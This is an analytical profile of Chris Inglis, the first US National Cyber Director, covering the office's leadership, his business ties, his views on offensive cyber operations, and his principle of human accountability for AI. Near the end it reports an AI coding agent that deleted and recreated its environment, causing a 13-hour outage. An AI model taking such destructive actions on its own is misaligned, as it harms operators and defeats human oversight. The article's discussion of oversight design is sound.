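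This was a sensible division, but the work Neuberger described that day did not fit it neatly. Some of it was about domestic resilience: a program in which about 150 utilities had improved their ability to detect attackers, new security requirements for pipelines, and efforts to get more authority over water systems. She also described how the White House had brought agencies and companies together after hackers broke into Microsoft Exchange email servers. This was before Inglis took office, but Section 1752 made the director responsible for coordinating plans for such responses.

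In its review, GAO listed the NSC, the budget office and Inglis's office as the main White House bodies supporting cybersecurity, but did not say whether they duplicated one another's work. It did describe one useful change. In 2020 GAO had asked the NSC to update the national cyber strategy, and by August 2022 Inglis's office was collecting the NSC's comments on a new one.

The objection therefore has some force, especially for critical infrastructure and emergencies. It is weaker for the national strategy and federal networks, where Inglis's office had distinct work to do. His answer also depended on goodwill. He and Neuberger could agree on a division of labor, but the law did not require their successors to follow it, and any president could change it.

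### After Inglis

Inglis stepped down on 15 February 2023, 19 months after taking office in July 2021. Some press reports said he served 17 months. That count was correct in December 2022, when news outlets first reported that he planned to leave, so later reports may have repeated it.

Acting directors ran the office for the next ten months. Harry Coker, another former NSA official, won Senate confirmation in December 2023 and left when Biden's term ended in January 2025. Trump chose Sean Cairncross, a former Republican National Committee official with little background in cybersecurity. Inglis supported him, and the Senate confirmed him in August 2025. Technical knowledge may matter less in this job than having the president's confidence, since the director has few other ways to make agencies cooperate.

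Cairncross was no longer director by November 2026. According to *Kirsten Davies to become national cyber director nominee* (Starks, 2026), Trump first made Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, acting director, then decided within days to nominate her for the permanent job. She could not be both, so Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, took over temporarily while keeping his existing post.

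The commissioners wanted a permanent office, unlike the old coordinator's job, which Bolton could abolish without asking Congress. The office has survived two changes of president, but its leadership has been less stable. None of the three confirmed directors stayed for two years, and the office had no confirmed director for about a quarter of the time between July 2021 and November 2026. Senate confirmation probably contributed to those gaps, because a new director has to wait for a vote that an ordinary White House adviser does not need.

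The office's influence has also continued to depend on the president. Section 1752 did not put the director in charge of writing the national strategy, but the office led that work under Biden. Clayton's appointment was another presidential choice, and it gave a full-time coordinating job to someone who already had to oversee the intelligence agencies.

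## Teaching, company boards and views on AI and cyber defense

Inglis taught part-time, sat on company boards and advised public bodies during the seven years between leaving the NSA and joining the White House, and he has done so again since stepping down in February 2023. Since then he has also spoken publicly about AI and offensive cyber operations.

### From slide rules to Snowden

Between 2014 and 2021 Inglis was the Looker Distinguished Visiting Professor for Cyber Studies at the Naval Academy, where he had taught engineering as a young officer. The academy's cyber operations degree combines programming, networks and cryptography with policy, law and ethics. His biographies don't list his courses, but his talks and interviews give a better idea of what he tries to teach.

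Inglis sometimes shows audiences a slide rule he has owned for more than 50 years and calls it his first computer. In a 2023 interview with the Israeli newspaper Calcalist, *We don’t all need to know exactly how AI works*, he explained that he does this because technology goes out of date ever faster, so people should stay at the center. He complained that most users are "app kids" who can install a program but don't know who protects their data, or what happens when a link runs someone else's code with their permissions. He wanted every citizen to learn this, as children learn to cross a busy street.

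Inglis also uses the Snowden leak as a lesson for managers. He discussed it in February 2026 on a podcast for corporate security chiefs, CISO Tradecraft's *A Life of Service*. According to the host's write-up, CISO Tradecraft's *The CISO Masterclass in Power, Purpose, and Performance*, Snowden had become angry at work and logged in when he was not on site. The personnel, building and computer security systems did not alert one another, so nobody connected these signs. Inglis also thought the NSA should have explained its work to its employees and the public before someone else did. He was more self-critical here than in his 2013 testimony, when he said investigators did not yet know where the internal checks had failed.

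After leaving the White House, Inglis returned to teaching at the Naval Academy and took the Milanovich Chair at the Air Force Academy, where he had been a cadet, according to INSA.

### Companies and public bodies

Inglis's *Public Financial Disclosure Report* (2022) lists positions he held at 12 companies at the start of 2021, not counting his own small consulting firm. The table gives the main ones, with his later roles.

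| Kind | Organization and role | 2014–2021 | Since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | Paladin Capital: part-time managing director, then strategic adviser | June 2014–June 2021 | Since May 2023 |
| Company boards | Huntington Bancshares, a bank | May 2016–June 2021 | Since 2023 |
| | FedEx | November 2015–June 2021 | None |
| | AIG, an insurer | None | Since 2024 |
| Security firms | Securonix: consultant, then nonvoting director | June 2014–June 2021 | None |
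| | Blackpoint Cyber: director | November 2014–June 2021 | None |
| Defense firms | ManTech: consultant | February 2019–June 2021 | None |
| | Elbit Systems of America: director | September 2020–June 2021 | None |
| Consulting | WestExec Advisors: senior adviser | September 2018–April 2021 | None |
| Public advice | Defense Science Board | March 2019–February 2021 | None |
| | CISA's Cybersecurity Advisory Committee | None | Joined by May 2023; probably ended January 2025 |
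| Nonprofit research | MITRE: board member | None | Since 2024 |

Paladin is a venture capital firm that invests in cybersecurity and other advanced technology. Its advisory group meets at least quarterly and helps the investment staff find deals and assess questions such as which uses of AI are realistic. Other members have included Jim Langevin, a former congressman, and Ciaran Martin, who ran Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, according to Axios' *First national cyber director eyes life after the White House* (2023).

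On company boards, Inglis focuses mainly on technology risk. He thinks directors tend to treat computers like a motor pool that should just work, even though the business could not survive without them. According to CISO Tradecraft, he advises security chiefs to avoid the word "cyber" for a week and talk about the promises the company has made to its customers.

He still appeared to hold his main business roles in 2026. AIG's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) lists him as a member of its risk and audit committees, a Paladin adviser and a nominee for another year on its board. Huntington's *Form* (2026), a notice to shareholders, also lists him as a nominee for another year on the bank's board.

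Paladin's biography of Inglis still lists him on the CISA committee, but this is probably out of date because the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees in January 2025. He had lost his seat on the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon on technology, in a similar way in February 2021, when Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin dismissed the members of the department's advisory boards.

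### Moving between government and industry

Inglis's career raises an obvious conflict-of-interest question, because companies that sold security products or worked for the government had paid him before he oversaw federal cybersecurity policy, and he returned to some of them afterwards. WestExec drew particular attention because one of its founders, Antony Blinken, became Biden's secretary of state. The American Prospect reported in July 2021 that Inglis's clients there had included CrowdStrike and Virtru, which both sell security products.

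Under his 2021 ethics agreement, Inglis gave up his outside positions and cashed out his stock options. By the end of August, seven weeks after he took office, he had received about $3.5 million for options and for his interests in Paladin's funds. He had also sold shares in Securonix and FedEx worth at least $2 million. His consulting firm stayed dormant. Biden's ethics pledge barred him for two years from working on specific matters, such as contracts, that involved a former employer or client. Ethics officials certified his 2022 report as complying with the law.

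When he left office in 2023, Inglis still held deferred shares in the bank Huntington worth between $500,000 and $1 million, according to his *Public Financial Disclosure Report* (Inglis, 2023). He rejoined the bank's board that year.

These measures removed most of his financial interest in security companies, but they could not rule out his going back. Paladin announced his return about three months after he resigned. Tougher security requirements, which his office favored, would probably increase demand for the kind of companies Paladin invests in. None of this shows that he favored anyone, and there were good public reasons for the policy. Inglis told Axios that he was "legal and honor bound" not to use his former access to help a company, though outsiders cannot easily check whether he keeps that promise.

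The overlap was arguably greater before he took office. In 2019 and 2020 he helped write the Solarium Commission's recommendations while holding stock options in security firms.

### The hammer and the anvil

Inglis is best known for promoting resilience while in office, but he does not think resilience is enough. In December 2025 the McCrary Institute, a cyber policy center at Auburn University, published a task force report on offensive cyber operations. Inglis was one of the task force's four chairs, according to the McCrary Institute's (2026) testimony to a House subcommittee. In Auburn University's *McCrary Institute releases paper encouraging a thoughtful strategy for more offensive cyber* (2026), he called the report a "must read," but his endorsement carries little weight because he helped lead the task force.

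He gave his reasons in January 2026 on the institute's podcast, Cyber Focus, in an interview that Kauffman summarized in *Former National Cyber Director Chris Inglis*. Inglis said that a hammer needs an anvil, and that choosing between resilience and imposing consequences on attackers is a "false choice." Good defenses turn away many criminals, who look for easy targets. A hostile state has the money and patience to keep trying, and since no defense is perfect, it will sometimes get in. The United States therefore needs a way to impose consequences for such attacks. But threats of retaliation are less convincing if the country making them can't withstand an attack.

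This fits what he said about crime in The Cipher Brief's *Former U.S. Cyber Chief*, an October 2025 interview from a conference in Riyadh. He said governments would never catch every cybercriminal and should focus on making cybercrime too hard to carry out successfully. He also wanted the United States to keep following international norms even when its opponents did not, because breaking them would hurt its own citizens and drive away allies.

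Before 2018, American officials held back partly because they did not want to militarize the internet. Inglis's most debatable claim is that "perhaps our restraint was escalatory," presumably because attackers who faced no consequences went on to try more. He called 2017 a turning point. That year North Korea's WannaCry attack and Russia's NotPetya attack spread to computers around the world.

In 2018 the Pentagon adopted "defend forward," a strategy of disrupting attackers closer to where they operate, before they reach American networks. A presidential directive, NSPM-13, also made it easier to delegate approval for cyber operations. Inglis considers the strategy defensive. He also thinks US law makes it harder to carry out than it should be, because intelligence collection and military operations come under separate parts of the legal code, even though he estimates that the two are about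 90 percent the same work in cyberspace.

The two 2017 attacks are weak evidence for his claim about restraint. Both spread partly through EternalBlue, a hacking tool that the NSA developed and then lost control of. Microsoft had released a fix in March, two months before WannaCry, so faster updating would have prevented much of the damage. The United States was also only partly restrained before 2018. It and Israel are widely believed to have built Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010. Other governments may have learned from that as well as from American caution.

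Serious attacks also continued after 2018. Russia's SolarWinds operation came two years later. Sutton (2026), the Pentagon's senior cyber policy official, told Congress that China's strategy still focused on placing disruptive capabilities in advance. Things might have been worse without the new approach, and Inglis did qualify his claim with "perhaps." But the record does not show that a more active posture deters major powers.

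Another objection is that offense takes attention and money from defense. The Trump administration's cyber strategy of March 2026 prioritized disrupting adversaries before they could act, a major change according to RUSI's *Brief, Bold and Beautiful?*. Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director, argued in Threat Beat's *Deterrence and the new National Cyber Strategy* (2026) that the country could no longer rely mainly on resilience and response. Uren (2026), in *Trump's Cyber Strategy… Great, Amazing, The Best Yet*, asked whether aggressive operations could make up for "lukewarm defensive efforts." By Inglis's reasoning they could not, since he says any hammer needs an anvil. His interview came two months before the strategy, so he was not commenting on it.

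### Capable machines, accountable people

Inglis's position on AI has stayed fairly consistent, though his demands have grown. In the 2023 interview with Calcalist, he said not everyone needed to know how AI works, as long as people controlled it. He compared it to a car, whose driver may not understand the engine but has an accelerator, a steering wheel and brakes. The comparison works less well for an AI agent, which can choose its own steps toward a goal and take many of them before anyone checks them.

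In October 2025, The Cipher Brief asked Inglis whether AI-driven cyber weapons might escalate conflicts. He said nobody would want a weapon that could change sides during a war, but he did want "highly capable" systems that could carry out a person's instructions on a scale no human could manage. He said he was not afraid of AI with human-like abilities but was "very nervous" about AI completely independent of people. He added that no one he knew was talking about making AI that independent.

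Inglis wanted human accountability to remain "on the loop," a phrase from military discussions of automation. A person *on* the loop supervises the system and can step in, whereas a person *in* the loop approves each action before it happens. He accepted that AI would think through some problems much faster than its supervisors.

Inglis offered the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's rules for robots as a model for AI's values: don't hurt people, obey them, and protect yourself, in that order. The order determines which rule a machine follows when two conflict. But many of Asimov's stories are about how the rules go wrong, and programmers would still have to define "harm" in a way a system could apply. The rules are also an odd answer to a question about weapons, since many weapons exist to hurt people.

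The version in CISO Tradecraft's February 2026 write-up is for companies, and its first rule is that AI should not harm the *organization*. This is a significant change, though the wording may be the host's. Asimov's first rule protected everyone, whereas an AI agent could follow this one and still harm customers or strangers.

The same write-up contains the clearest statement of Inglis's principle that a manager can delegate performance to AI but not accountability. His example was an AI called Lisa that could improve computer code instantly but could not explain why it had made its changes or what "improved" meant. Someone who must answer for the new code needs to know the reasons for the changes as well as how to stop the machine, which goes beyond having the controls of a car.

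### Who answers when no one can keep up?

Later that month, Inglis warned against completely removing people from the review of AI agents' actions, Axios reported in *How to protect against a major AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026). He said defenders would need to know who was responsible for a decision and why it was made. As an example, the newsletter cited a Financial Times report about Amazon's cloud service. An AI coding agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on, which took part of the service offline for 13 hours.

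Kevin Mandia, who founded the security company Mandiant, made a very different forecast in the same newsletter. He expected that within five years AI agents would carry out attacks and other agents would defend against them, with "not a lot of humans in either loop."

Mandia's prediction makes Inglis's October remark sound too reassuring, though it does not quite refute it. A defense system can become nearly independent without anyone proposing full independence, if its owners remove one approval after another to save time. But Mandia was predicting what would happen, not recommending it, and "not a lot" of people could still include someone to choose the agents' goals and take the blame for their mistakes. He also had a commercial interest, since he was starting an AI security company. By April, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*, he was its chief executive and was predicting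 a period in which attackers would have the advantage.

Speed is the main difficulty for Inglis's principle. In 2013 he could point to 22 people who approved fewer than 300 phone numbers in a year. If an AI agent took 10,000 actions an hour and each took a minute to review, one person could check only 60 of them. Checking them all would take 167 people, and the agent would have to wait for their reviews.

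A person can still be held responsible for actions she didn't see. Companies are often liable for what their employees do, and commanders answer for their units. But this kind of responsibility mostly determines who pays or resigns after something has gone wrong. It doesn't stop an AI agent from deleting a system, and it is unfair to a supervisor who had no realistic chance to intervene. Inglis's other requirement, knowing why a decision was made, can be met afterwards only if the system keeps reliable records. An AI's explanation may not be enough, because it may not match what produced the decision.

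Accountability could therefore work if people set limits in advance. An agent might block a suspicious connection on its own but need permission to delete data or shut down a power plant's controls. Sutton described a similar division at the Pentagon, where AI would take over lower-risk cyber work and people would concentrate on specialized tasks. FDD (2026), a Washington research institute, argued that auditability and accountability should be basic design requirements for government AI agents. Inglis has recommended telling staff exactly how much discretion they have, but he meant this as leadership advice, not as a method for controlling AI.

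Even good rules can weaken while a person officially remains on the loop. CFR, a foreign policy institute, warned that a company might discover its approval process had become automatic two years earlier without anyone deciding that it should. It also warned that a government agency's security review might become "a dashboard no one is required to read."

Inglis has stated a principle but has not specified which actions need approval, what records an AI agent must keep or how quickly a supervisor must be able to stop it. He also did not say in these interviews how much speed he would give up for human review. The delay could put defenders at a serious disadvantage, because attackers need not wait for such review. An article in Just Security cites Anthropic's November 2025 report that a China-linked group had used the company's Claude model for espionage with minimal human input.
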